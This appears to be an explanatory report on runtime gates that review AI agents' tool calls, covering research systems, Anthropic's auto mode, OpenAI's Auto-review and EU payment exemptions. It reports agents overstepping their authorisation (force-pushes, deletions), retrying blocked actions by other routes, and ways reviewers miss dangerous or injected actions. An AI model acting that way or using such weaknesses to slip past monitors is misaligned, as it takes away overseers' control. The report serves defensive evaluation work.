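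In a simulated benchmark, attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with LoopHarness, compared with 88.4–97.6% for other configurations, and agents still completed 96.9% of the clean target tasks. Each type of attack broke a rule that LoopHarness explicitly checks, so the test provides little evidence about attacks that don't break any of those rules. Attackers can also disrupt legitimate work by triggering a halt on purpose. The tested version had no procedure for clearing an alert, and when an attacker's only aim was to trigger one, no episode completed all its legitimate work.

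## Fallbacks when the threshold is crossed

A gate can use six fallbacks, one of which is to halt the agent, as LoopHarness does. They differ in their drawbacks and in which errors they remove. Which ones are possible depends largely on whether anyone can undo the call.

### Six responses

Verification compares the call with evidence that the agent may not have used. For an invoice, the gate can look up the account number on file or check whether the firm has already paid the bill. This adds some computation and a short delay. It finds errors that the evidence contradicts, such as a mistyped account number, but not errors in the evidence itself. If a fraudster has already changed the account on file, the fraudulent payment will pass the check. The gate can verify almost any call if it has an independent source to check it against.

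Simulation runs the call on a copy, and staging holds back its effects until the gate has checked them. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does both. Changes to local files go into a shadow copy, while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. At the end of the task, the system checks all the changes and actions together and either commits or discards them. In one example, an agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and posts the summary to a team channel. Each call looks normal, so the system can detect the leak only by tracing the summary back to the logs. On 45 risky workflows, unprotected agents violated a policy every time. Adaptations of existing defences prevented 14 of the violations, and Cordon prevented all 45.

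A system can stage a payment only before sending it. While the payment is in the outbox, the agent has no reply from the bank, so any step that needs one must wait. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services accept tentative requests, which take effect only after a second, confirming message. Without such support, an agent that pays by mistake has only an identifier for the request and whatever compensation the service offers, such as a refund.

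Asking the user can supply information that no check would find. *SABER* (2025) gives an example from τ-bench, a benchmark where agents serve simulated airline and shop customers. A customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two cards on file, and looking them up doesn't show which one the customer meant. By the paper's count, the instructions had too little detail in 31 of 50 airline tasks and 53 of 115 retail tasks. Asking takes little computation, but someone has to be there to answer, so an agent that pays bills overnight can't rely on it.

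With approval, the agent prepares the complete call and a person only decides whether it may run. The reviewer can catch a payment that matches every record but makes no business sense. Approval takes the most attention of the fallbacks, and the call waits until someone replies, which may be too late for a bill due today. It is also only as reliable as the reviewer, and people often approve such requests too readily.

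A gate can also substitute a safer action. It might move a file to a recycling folder instead of deleting it, save an email as a draft instead of sending it, or pay the account on file instead of the one in the call. This avoids the harm of the original call, but the result may not be what the user wanted, and the gate needs a rule or a model to choose the substitute. Some calls, such as a transfer that must arrive today, have no reversible version.

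Stopping the call requires no further evidence, user input or substitute action. It prevents all the harm the call would have done but also gives up all of its benefit. Agents sometimes retry by another route, so stopping one call may not prevent the action.

### When stopping does harm

Suppose an agent is moving a shop's orders to a new database. It switches the website to the new database, which makes sense only if the older orders will be copied there too, and then starts copying them. If the gate stops the copying halfway, staff can see only some of the orders, and customers can't return items that the new database has no record of.

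One remedy is to reverse the steps already taken. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) does this with the compensating steps of a saga. But each compensating step is another tool call, with its own risks. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) points out that such a step needs permission and can fail. In the migration, switching the website back would hide any orders placed since the original switch, unless the agent copied them across first. If other agents had changed the same data in the meantime, the repair would have to account for those changes too.

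Papers differ on whether a repair needs its own authorisation. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a policy that permits an action also permits its compensation if the conditions for the action later cease to hold. *Agent libOS* (2026) records whether each operation can be rolled back, but treats compensation as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. Automatic permission lets a repair start immediately. Separate authorisation makes it harder to disguise a harmful call as a repair, but it can leave the shop with half its orders until someone responds.

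The system also has to determine which steps took effect. If a bank's server returns an error, the payment may still have gone through, and an agent that retries it could pay twice. Few systems deal with any of this. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of the 435 works it examined.

Checking the whole migration before its first irreversible step is safer, because stopping then leaves the old database in use. A gate that scores one call at a time can do this only if the agent submits its plan in advance.

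### Labelling what can be undone

The simplest label separates calls that change something from calls that only read. *SABER* examined how much this distinction matters for success on τ-bench, using runs by three models from 2025. State-changing calls made up only 14–18% of steps. The analysis compared the number of calls of each kind in each run with the number in a correct reference run, then used logistic regression to estimate how the difference affected the odds of success. One state-changing call too many or too few cut the odds by 55–92% on airline tasks and 87–96% on retail tasks. For read-only calls, the reduction was below 10%.

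The paper is inconsistent about these figures. Elsewhere it gives ranges of 57–82% and 7–15%, and 96% and 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks. The difference is large in every version, but τ-bench's scoring accounts for some of it. The benchmark compares the final database with the expected one, so a missing refund fails the task but an unnecessary search doesn't.

Before each state-changing call, the paper's safeguard reminds the agent of the relevant rules and has a second model describe the call in plain language and ask the user to confirm it. This interrupts about one turn in six. On corrected versions of the benchmark, the success rate of Qwen3-Thinking-235B rose from 58.5% to 78.2% on airline tasks and from 66.9% to 77.7% on retail tasks. On the airline tasks, the reminder and the confirmation each added about 10 points on its own.

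Claude Sonnet 4 played the customers in these tests, so the gains may not carry over to people who skim the requests. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks with no user to ask, the reminder alone added about 4 points. The agent's first action after the user replies runs without another check, so the agent could make a different call from the one the user confirmed.

Two classes can't separate moving a file from sending a wire transfer. Iyer and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use three risk tiers in a method they call risk-aware causal gating:

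- Low-risk tools only read, or affect only the agent's own working state.
- Medium-risk tools make reversible or limited changes to the user's data, such as moving a file.
- High-risk tools are irreversible, visible to outsiders or able to transfer value. Examples are sending an email, deleting a file and paying.

Two people labelled about 100 tools and took the higher tier wherever they disagreed. Setting the tier too high only adds an authorisation step, but setting it too low can expose a dangerous tool.

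The method hides medium- and high-risk tools from the agent until the task needs them and a trusted source has authorised their use, for instance by confirming an email's recipient. If no trusted source can authorise a tool, it stays hidden and the system asks for outside help. The method also looks for safer routes to the goal. Each step adds 1 to a route's penalty, and a high-risk tool adds another 8 at the default setting, so the method prefers a safe route even if it is seven steps longer.

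Iyer and Suresh Babu tested seven language models on tasks with planted instructions. When the models saw every tool the next step required, regardless of risk, they called the attacker's chosen tool in 25% of trials. With risk-aware causal gating, they never called it. The 25% reflects the design of the test, since 20 of the 80 tasks contained a risky shortcut. In a separate test where attackers could forge the authorisation, 25% of attacks succeeded. The method also doesn't check a tool's inputs, so it won't catch a wrong account number once the user has authorised a payment.

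### POLAR's undo search

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, use reversibility itself as the score. For each tool that changes something, a person records which of five relations applies:

1. Another tool exactly reverses the change. The score is the author's confidence in this, from 0 to 1.
2. The tool can reverse its own change while some condition holds. The score is the author's confidence if the condition holds and zero otherwise.
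3. Another call compensates for the change at a stated loss, such as a rebooking fee. The loss reduces the score.
4. The call uses up something irreplaceable, such as a single-use certificate. The score is zero.
5. The effect reaches outsiders, as an email does. The score is zero.

Before a call runs, the program searches these records for a sequence of calls that would undo it. The sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and the gate blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if no complete sequence exists. For example, a sequence with steps scored 0.99 and 0.855 gets 0.855 and passes. If one of the effects to undo is a sent email, the score is zero.

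The decision doesn't use a language model, and anyone can read the reason for a block. But the records can be wrong, and the search doesn't test whether the undo sequence would work. The score also doesn't estimate whether the call is a mistake, so a correct payment and a fraudulent one get the same score.

Kang and colleagues tested the gate on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telecom domain. They attempted 150 runs for each combination of agent and domain. The table shows the average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, without and with the gate.

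| Agent | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.291 → 0.473 | 0.047 → 0.076 | 0.009 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.351 → 0.462 | 0.213 → 0.113 | 0.030 → 0.068 |
| Nemotron 9B | 0.277 → 0.387 | 0.168 → 0.135 | 0.133 → 0.081 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.370 → 0.478 | 0.101 → 0.076 | 0.012 → 0.011 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.527 → 0.453 | 0.455 → 0.213 | 0.093 → 0.113 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.660 → 0.541 | 0.383 → 0.173 | 0.327 → 0.267 |

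Reward rose in eight of the 18 combinations. On airline tasks, it rose for the four weaker agents and fell for the two stronger ones. Some of the averages leave out many runs that ended in technical errors. When Kang and colleagues compared only matching runs, Gemini's airline gain shrank from 0.109 to 0.067, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

The gate blocked 1,745 calls in all. For GPT-OSS on retail tasks, 150 of the blocked calls were returns of delivered goods and 103 were exchanges, both legitimate customer requests. Blocking them probably explains much of the loss in that domain.

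The undo search may not be responsible for the airline gains either. The airline records contain no exact inverses, so a version of the gate that accepted only exact inverses blocked nearly every change. This version raised Qwen3 8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full gate in the same tests. Perhaps weak agents make so many wrong changes that blocking most of them helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown an advantage over a simple conservative blocker, and that task reward doesn't measure prevented harm.

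### CASEL's rule for choosing a response

CASEL, the gate from Zhang and colleagues, uses reversibility only to decide which responses are possible. Its risk score is the expected loss, *r* = *pc*, where *p* is the probability of failure and *c* is a consequence score between 0 and 1. CASEL calculates *c* by multiplying a fixed severity for the tool by a factor for scope, such as the amount of a payment or the number of records affected.

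If the user's intent is too unclear, the gate asks for clarification. If the evidence is out of date and the gate can refresh it, it does so. Otherwise it picks the possible response *m* with the lowest cost

*J*(*m*) = γₘ*r* + λ*k*(*m*) + μ*q*(*m*).

Here γₘ is the share of failures that remain after the response, *k* is its compute cost, and *q* is the cost of interrupting people. The weights λ and μ convert these costs to the same scale as harm. The simulation used these values:

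| Response | Failures that remain | Compute cost | Possible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run directly | 100% | 0 | All calls |
| Verify | 42% | 1.0 | All calls |
| Sandbox (run on a copy) | 15% | 1.6 | Reversible changes |
| Approve | 4% | 2.2 | Irreversible calls with an estimated consequence of 0.55 or more |

Approval also had an interruption cost of 0.65, and the other responses had little or none.

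In an example with λ = 0.02 and μ = 0.015, three calls each have a 20% chance of being wrong. Each call gets the response with the lowest penalty, and the penalty for running it directly equals its score. A search with a consequence of 0.05 has a score of 0.01, compared with a penalty of 0.02 for verifying it, so it runs directly. A reversible edit with a consequence of 0.4 has a score of 0.08, compared with 0.05 for verifying and 0.04 for sandboxing, so it goes to the sandbox. A transfer with a consequence of 0.9 has a score of 0.18, compared with 0.10 for verifying and 0.06 for requesting approval, so it goes to a person. The main comparison had no separate threshold, and calls ran directly whenever doing so had the lowest penalty.

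Zhang and colleagues ran the simulation with 20 random seeds. Each seed had 120,000 test actions, grouped into 6,000 trajectories of 20 actions each, and 40,000 separate actions for calibration. Read-only actions made up 58% of the actions, reversible ones 28% and irreversible ones 14%. A trajectory counted as harmful if any action with a consequence of 0.45 or more failed, and as successful if no action failed. All the gates in the table used the same amount of computation.

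| Rule | Harmful trajectories | Average harm | Successful trajectories | Actions sent for approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 32.76% | 0.428 | 29.5% | 0% |
| Highest probability of failure first | 14.75% | 0.184 | 48.8% | 6.9% |
| Highest *pc* first | 5.82% | 0.120 | 46.3% | 12.6% |
| CASEL | 7.02% | 0.123 | 47.0% | 8.7% |
| CASEL, verification only | 15.53% | 0.194 | 46.6% | 0% |
| CASEL with a trajectory budget | 11.82% | 0.167 | 45.8% | 4.3% |

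CASEL halved the share of harmful trajectories compared with the gate that ranked calls by probability alone. The simpler gate that ranked calls by *pc* and gave the riskiest ones the strongest possible response matched that reduction, but it sent 45% more actions for approval. The cost rule therefore saves people's time but doesn't prevent more harm than the simpler gate.

The choice of responses mattered more. When CASEL could only verify, the rate of harmful trajectories rose to 15.53%, slightly above that of the probability gate with the full set of responses. Verification left 42% of failures in place, and without the sandbox or approval, the gate had no stronger response to the most dangerous calls.

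The trajectory budget added up the estimated risk of the calls that ran directly and sent any call that would push the total past 0.08 to a stronger response. This resembles the run-level limits in the previous section, but here it increased harm. Late in a trajectory, the gate used computation on low-risk calls. The estimates were also lower than the true risk on 54% of the steps that ran directly, so the total didn't reliably limit harm.

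In a separate test, 10% of actions lacked some information about what the user wanted. Zhang and colleagues assumed that verification and the sandbox would not reduce the resulting errors, that approval would halve them, and that asking the user would remove 95% of them. When it could ask questions, CASEL reduced harmful trajectories from 19.1% to 8.4%. Without the signal for unclear intent, the rate was 18.5% with the same amount of compute.

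The results depend heavily on accurate estimates. Halving the estimated probabilities raised CASEL's rate of harmful trajectories from 7.02% to 16.6%, and halving the estimated consequences raised it to 18.8%. In both cases, CASEL underestimated the expected harm of running too many dangerous calls. Halving the effectiveness of every response raised the rate to 21.0%. CASEL still did better in these tests than the probability gate, which had rates between 23.4% and 25.9% with the same amount of compute.

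All these figures use assumed rather than measured effects of the responses. The assumption that only 4% of failures remain after approval is especially optimistic, because it requires reviewers to catch 24 of every 25 errors. Zhang and colleagues plan to estimate the effects from real verifiers and rollbacks.

### Learning the fallback

A gate can also learn what to do in place of a risky action. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) trains a monitor and a fallback policy together. The monitor predicts whether an action will lead to a violation later, even if the action looks harmless. When it predicts one, the policy supplies another action. The system, ReGuard, is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model.

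Training starts from a margin ℓ(*s*), which measures how far a state *s* is from failure and is negative in a failed state. The value of a situation *z* is the best worst-case margin that any policy π could achieve from there:

*V*(*z*) = max over π of [min over *t* of ℓ(*s*ₜ)].

If the value is negative, failure is unavoidable. The monitor estimates a similar quantity, *Q*(*z*, *a*), for each action *a*, assuming that the fallback takes over afterward. If *Q* is positive, the agent's action runs. Otherwise, the fallback's best action replaces it.

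ReGuard learns *Q* by trial and error in a simulator. After each action, it updates its estimate towards

(1 − *d*) · ℓ(*s*′) + *d* · min{ℓ(*s*′), max over *a*′ of *Q*(*z*′, *a*′)},

where the prime marks the next step and *d* is a number below 1. The minimum carries a later failure back to the actions that led to it, and a higher *d* gives later steps more weight.

One of the shopping tests shows how this differs from looking one step ahead. A cart held seven items worth $469.89, the budget was $50, and the agent could remove five items before checkout. An untrained Llama model removed items priced at $68.50, $23.95 and $14.47. Each removal lowered the total, so a check on single steps would have had no grounds for blocking any of them. But after the third, the lowest total the agent could reach with its two remaining removals was $50.99, so it was bound to exceed the budget. An ideal monitor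 would have blocked the removal of the $14.47 item. The model ended with a cart of $118.98.

ReGuard kept seven of eight such carts within budget, compared with five for the untrained Llama 3.1 8B. GPT-4o also managed seven without special training. Eight carts are too few to rank the systems reliably.

In the driving test, a simulated car had to pass obstacles using only written descriptions of their distances and angles. With ReGuard steering throughout, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs. A version given the exact positions succeeded in 85.2%, and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, the best of five larger models without special training, succeeded in 39.5%. ReGuard's monitor overestimated its own fallback, flagging as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which the fallback failed to recover.

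Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a gate for three Llama agents, intervening only when the monitor predicted failure. ReGuard achieved the highest success rate with all three. A version of Llama Guard trained on driving data had fewer failures, but only because it responded by stopping, which ended the simulation before a crash, whereas a car at speed can't stop instantly. Adding a separately trained recovery policy to this guard improved success very little, because the guard looked only one step ahead and often detected danger too late to avoid a crash.

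In the third test, ReGuard advised a simulated driver played by another language model. Its advice reduced failures from 54.7% to 25.4% with an ordinary driver, and from 67.8% to 57.1% with one who responded only to urgent warnings. Pandya and colleagues gave ReGuard the correct steering direction, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a safe action.

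Training ReGuard requires a simulator that reliably shows the consequences of each action. A cart or a simple car is easy to simulate, but a bank's response to a mistaken transfer or the effect of deleting a database on hidden systems that depend on it is much harder. ReGuard also learns one fixed definition of failure, so a firm that changed its spending limit might have to train it again.

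## Gates in use for coding agents and payments

Most of the gates described so far have run only in simulations or on recordings. Anthropic and OpenAI have each built one into a coding agent that people use for everyday work. In both, a reviewer (a language model that checks another agent's proposed actions) approves or denies commands that would otherwise wait for the user. Payment firms in the EU have used risk scores for longer, to decide which customers must prove their identity before paying.

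### How auto mode reviews a call

Anthropic's gate for Claude Code is called auto mode. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, reported its launch on 24 March 2026. Before that, users could approve each command themselves, confine the agent to a sandbox, or turn off all the checks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that most calls still run without review:

- File reads and searches run directly, as do commands that the user has approved in advance. Auto mode suspends advance approvals that are broad enough to run arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command.
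- Edits to files in the project folder run directly, because the user can inspect them later through version control.

The reviewer checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because the agent might use them to justify a bad call, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. Anthropic also removes tool outputs because they could contain instructions planted by an attacker. A separate scanner checks the outputs and warns the agent about suspicious text.

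Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other inputs. The reviewer did worse on a test set of real dangerous actions when it also read the agent's messages and the tool outputs. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked some actions that users had plainly asked for.

Removing this material also hides where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. In the PocketOS case, a reviewer with auto mode's inputs could have read the deletion request but not the file that held the token.

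The review has two stages. In the first, the model outputs a single token to say whether the call should be blocked, and it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Calls it doesn't flag run immediately. For a flagged call, the model reads the same material again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. The second stage can therefore release a harmless call but can't catch a harmful one that the first stage let through.

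After a denial, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without working around the block. After three denials in a row or 20 in one session, decisions go back to the user. If no user was present, the March version ended the run at either limit. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current version only refuses the action and lets the agent continue.

The limit matters because repeated attempts raise the chance that one gets past the gate. With a 17% miss rate and independent errors, at least one of three attempts would get through 43% of the time. Similar attempts would probably get similar verdicts, though, so the errors may not be independent.

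### The March 2026 results

Anthropic published three measurements with its description of the design. The first used 10,000 real tool calls by its employees' agents. The second used 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third used 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

| | False alarms, real calls | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, synthetic data leaks |
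|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms but let more harmful actions through. A false alarm usually leads to only one retry. Even so, most denials could be mistaken, as in the invoice example. If one call in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 17% of the denials would be justified.

The 17% miss rate is uncertain because the sample is small. If the reviewer missed 9 of the 52 actions, the 95% confidence interval is about 9% to 30%. The first stage's 6.6% doesn't correspond to a whole number of actions out of 52, so the published rates may be averages over several runs. The sample also includes only actions that an employee denied or that someone flagged afterwards. It leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might also miss more often.

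In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tries a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The reviewer detects the force-push but treats the request as permission for it. Anthropic tried to correct this by changing the instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

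The current rules are meant to define consent more precisely. Anthropic's *Auto mode config* separates blocks that a user can lift from blocks that nobody can lift within auto mode. By default, nobody can lift the block on sending data to outsiders. To lift a block that can be lifted, the user has to describe the exact action, so "force-push this branch" is enough and "clean up the repo" isn't. The reviewer still has to interpret the user's messages correctly, which it failed to do in March.

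Auto mode's reviewer returns a verdict without a calibrated probability, and the wording of its instructions determines how strict it is. A firm therefore can't multiply its output by a possible loss, as the cost rule requires, or use labelled cases to choose a threshold. The probability that the first stage assigns to its single output token could serve as a raw score, but it would need recalibration first, and Anthropic doesn't describe using it this way.

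### Harm the reviewer doesn't see

Independent tests have found much higher miss rates on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on 128 requests for server and infrastructure work. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, extent or risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of the dangerous ones.

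Dangerous actions got through partly because 93 of the 253 actions were edits to project files, which skip review. The miss rate was highest in clean-up tasks, at 92.9%. When the usual command was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing a file that recorded the system's state. Among the 160 actions that the reviewer did check, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and stopped 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap between their result and Anthropic's 17% to their deliberately ambiguous requests. Their figures cover one difficult kind of work in an early version of the product.

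A command's effects can also be unclear from its text. The command `make clean` runs whatever a project's build file specifies, which might delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asked the agent to run also deleted or overwrote a protected file. With auto mode, 62.7% of the tasks ended in harm.

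The researchers then replaced auto mode's reviewer with their own system, CAPER. It runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, summarises the changes and uses a language model to check whether they fit the user's request. If the check fails, CAPER restores the earlier state. With the same agent and reviewing model, the harm rate fell to 6.9%. On 682 other coding tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%.

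These tests used GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent and GPT-5.6 Luna as the reviewing model, so the results apply to auto mode's design and rules more than to Anthropic's own models. CAPER also cuts off network access during the trial run, so although it can detect an attempt to contact a bank, it can't show what the bank would have done.

### Approval fatigue and the tester study

Approval fatigue means people pay less attention to requests after approving many of them. Anthropic reported in March that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. A high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since a careful person would approve 99% of prompts if 1% were dangerous. Better evidence is that users began a quarter of interactive sessions with permission checks turned off.

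*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, actions were approved automatically, for instance because the user had turned off the prompts. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. More prompts may therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion with a model in which each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, though it didn't test the model on people.

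Anthropic's August study measured the problem more directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured.

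| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode stopped 89.0% of the same commands. Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode's would have stopped only six more, or about 5% of those that auto mode allowed. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

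With more than 1,000 testers, chance can't explain so large a difference, but the study may not represent ordinary work well. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, and someone responsible for a live database might read more carefully. Each tester faced only one planted command, and Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the vendor used. If it used only a few, auto mode's 89% would depend heavily on which ones. The commands were also chosen to be clearly dangerous, whereas many of the misses in March involved an ambiguous request.

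The study doesn't compare false alarms, meaning how much harmless work each kind of review would have stopped. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product while preparing to make it the default. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but points out that 11% of the commands would still have run and asks for more independent confirmation.

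Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with auto mode. Harm counted as serious if a language model scored it at least 7 out of 10, which is about the level of deleting rows from a production database. Users chose their own mode, so people who approved commands manually may have been doing riskier work.

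The AI safety company Apollo Research also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Auto mode's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the reviewer more information, including whether a code repository was public and whether it contained unsaved work. The improvement appeared on attacks Anthropic had never had access to, so the extra information seems to help beyond the cases used to choose it.

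### Auto mode as the default

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most other Claude apps on those plans the following week. The published safety data cover only Claude Code, and a reviewer whose rules concern force-pushes and cloud storage may perform differently when an agent handles email.

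Anthropic has since made auto mode the default on every Claude Code plan. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) confirmed this on 12 November in version 2.1.322. Manual approval is still the default for scripted runs and for organisations with the settings for US health-privacy law.

The gate has also changed since March. The default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6, and it now reads the project's standing instructions and information about unsaved work. If the reviewer gives no usable verdict, the action doesn't run. The March error rates are therefore for an older system. Anthropic hasn't published a new figure for the 52 overeager actions, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

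### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released Auto-review for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files it can change and whether it can use the network. It acts without review within those limits. It asks permission to go beyond them, for instance to contact a new website, and Auto-review sends that request to a reviewer instead of the user.

In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant tool calls with their outputs, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts through read-only actions, though it rarely does. OpenAI therefore accepts a risk that Anthropic tried to avoid, which is that the agent's explanations or an attacker's text might sway the reviewer. In return, the reviewer can often tell where a value came from.

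A denied agent must find a substantially safer method or ask the user. Auto-review interrupts the agent after three denials in a row, or after ten among its last 50 reviews. The user can approve one exact action for a single retry, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates how actions are routed at OpenAI, using 10,000 actions as an example. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The other 720 went to an automatic reviewer, whereas manual approval would have interrupted someone for each one. The reviewer approved 713 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

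Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of escalated actions that users had approved in March. This measures how rarely it blocks actions that users approved, so a reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The remaining 0.9% are false alarms only if the users were right to approve those actions, which the tester study gives reason to doubt.

To test safety, Trębacz and colleagues used mostly synthetic cases because OpenAI's own traffic contained too few dangerous ones. Auto-review denied 90.3% of overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers and irreversible operations. It also denied 99.3% of actions caused by planted instructions, but that figure covers only running an attacker's code, stealing secrets and uploading data. The rate falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included. Trębacz and colleagues say that most of the additional misses weren't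 serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed.

In a third result, the reviewer caught 96.1% of a set of difficult trajectories. A trajectory counted as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any action in it, so, as with DreamGuard, a rejection after the damage would count as a success.

OpenAI (2026) reports that human testers and automated attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands. Auto-review judges only requests to leave the sandbox, so a model that deliberately hid its aims could do harm inside it. Such a model could also write a request that looked innocent. Internally, OpenAI combines Auto-review with fixed rules, such as a list of blocked websites, and with logs that its security team can inspect.

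### Why the two sets of figures can't be compared

Auto-review's miss rate of 9.7% on overeager actions looks better than auto mode's 17%, but the companies tested different gates on different cases.

| | Auto mode, March 2026 | Auto-review, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What gets reviewed | Most calls other than reads, project edits and commands approved in advance | Requests to go beyond the sandbox |
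| Harmless actions stopped | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls | 0.9% of escalated actions that users had approved |
| Overeager actions missed | 17% of 52 real actions | 9.7% of synthetic actions |

The false alarm rates have different denominators. Auto-review's denials were 0.9% of escalated actions but 0.07% of all actions, since most actions stayed in the sandbox. The miss rates depend on how obvious the dangerous actions were, and neither company has tested its reviewer on the other's cases. A low miss rate among reviewed actions also leaves out harm from actions that are never sent to the reviewer. Wu, Chen and colleagues decided against testing Codex because most of the harms in their benchmarks would have happened inside its default sandbox, and so would not have been reviewed.

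Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test auto mode and OpenAI's Auto-review against the same attacks, which planted instructions in material that the agents would read. The test ran each of 72 scenarios ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review.

But the test compared whole products, so the results also depend on how well the models themselves resist attacks. With all permission checks turned off, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time, which left auto mode almost nothing to prevent. Without Auto-review, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time, and Auto-review cut that rate by about 70%. Repeated runs of the same scenario also aren't independent. If each scenario is counted once, zero successes in 72 scenarios is compatible with a true success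 rate of up to about 4%. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review after the test.

### Low-risk payments in EU law

EU law normally requires strong customer authentication for an online payment, which means the customer has to confirm it with two different kinds of evidence, such as a password and a fingerprint. Article 18 of Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389 lets a payment provider skip this step if it analyses the transaction in real time and finds the risk low. The provider can't use this exemption if it detects a warning sign, such as unusual spending, malware or an abnormal location.

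The provider designs its own risk score, but its fraud rate has to stay within limits set in the regulation's annex. The limits become stricter as the amount rises:

| Payment of up to | Card payments | Credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The exemption doesn't cover payments above €500. A provider with a card fraud rate of 0.05% could use it only for card payments of up to €250.

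The limits resemble the cost rule, under which the acceptable risk falls as the possible loss grows. If authentication cost the same for every payment, a limit of 0.13% at €100 would imply limits of 0.052% at €250 and 0.026% at €500. The actual card limits are slightly looser at €250 and much stricter at €500.

However, these limits apply to a provider's overall fraud rate, not to the risk of a single payment. The rate is the value of fraudulent remote payments of one type divided by the value of all such payments, over 90 days. It includes payments that customers authenticated, so the rate among exempt payments can be much higher than the limit. Suppose a provider handles €100 million in card payments and exempts €10 million of it. At a limit of 0.06%, total fraud can reach €60,000. If authenticated payments account for €27,000 of that, exempt payments can account for the other €33,000,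 a rate of 0.33%.

A provider that exceeds a limit must notify its regulator. If it exceeds the limit for two consecutive quarters, it must stop using the exemption for payments in that range until it has stayed within the limit for one quarter. The rule tests a gate by its results, which is possible because customers' fraud reports supply labels. Coding agents have no comparable source of labels, and Anthropic had only 52 real examples of overeager actions.

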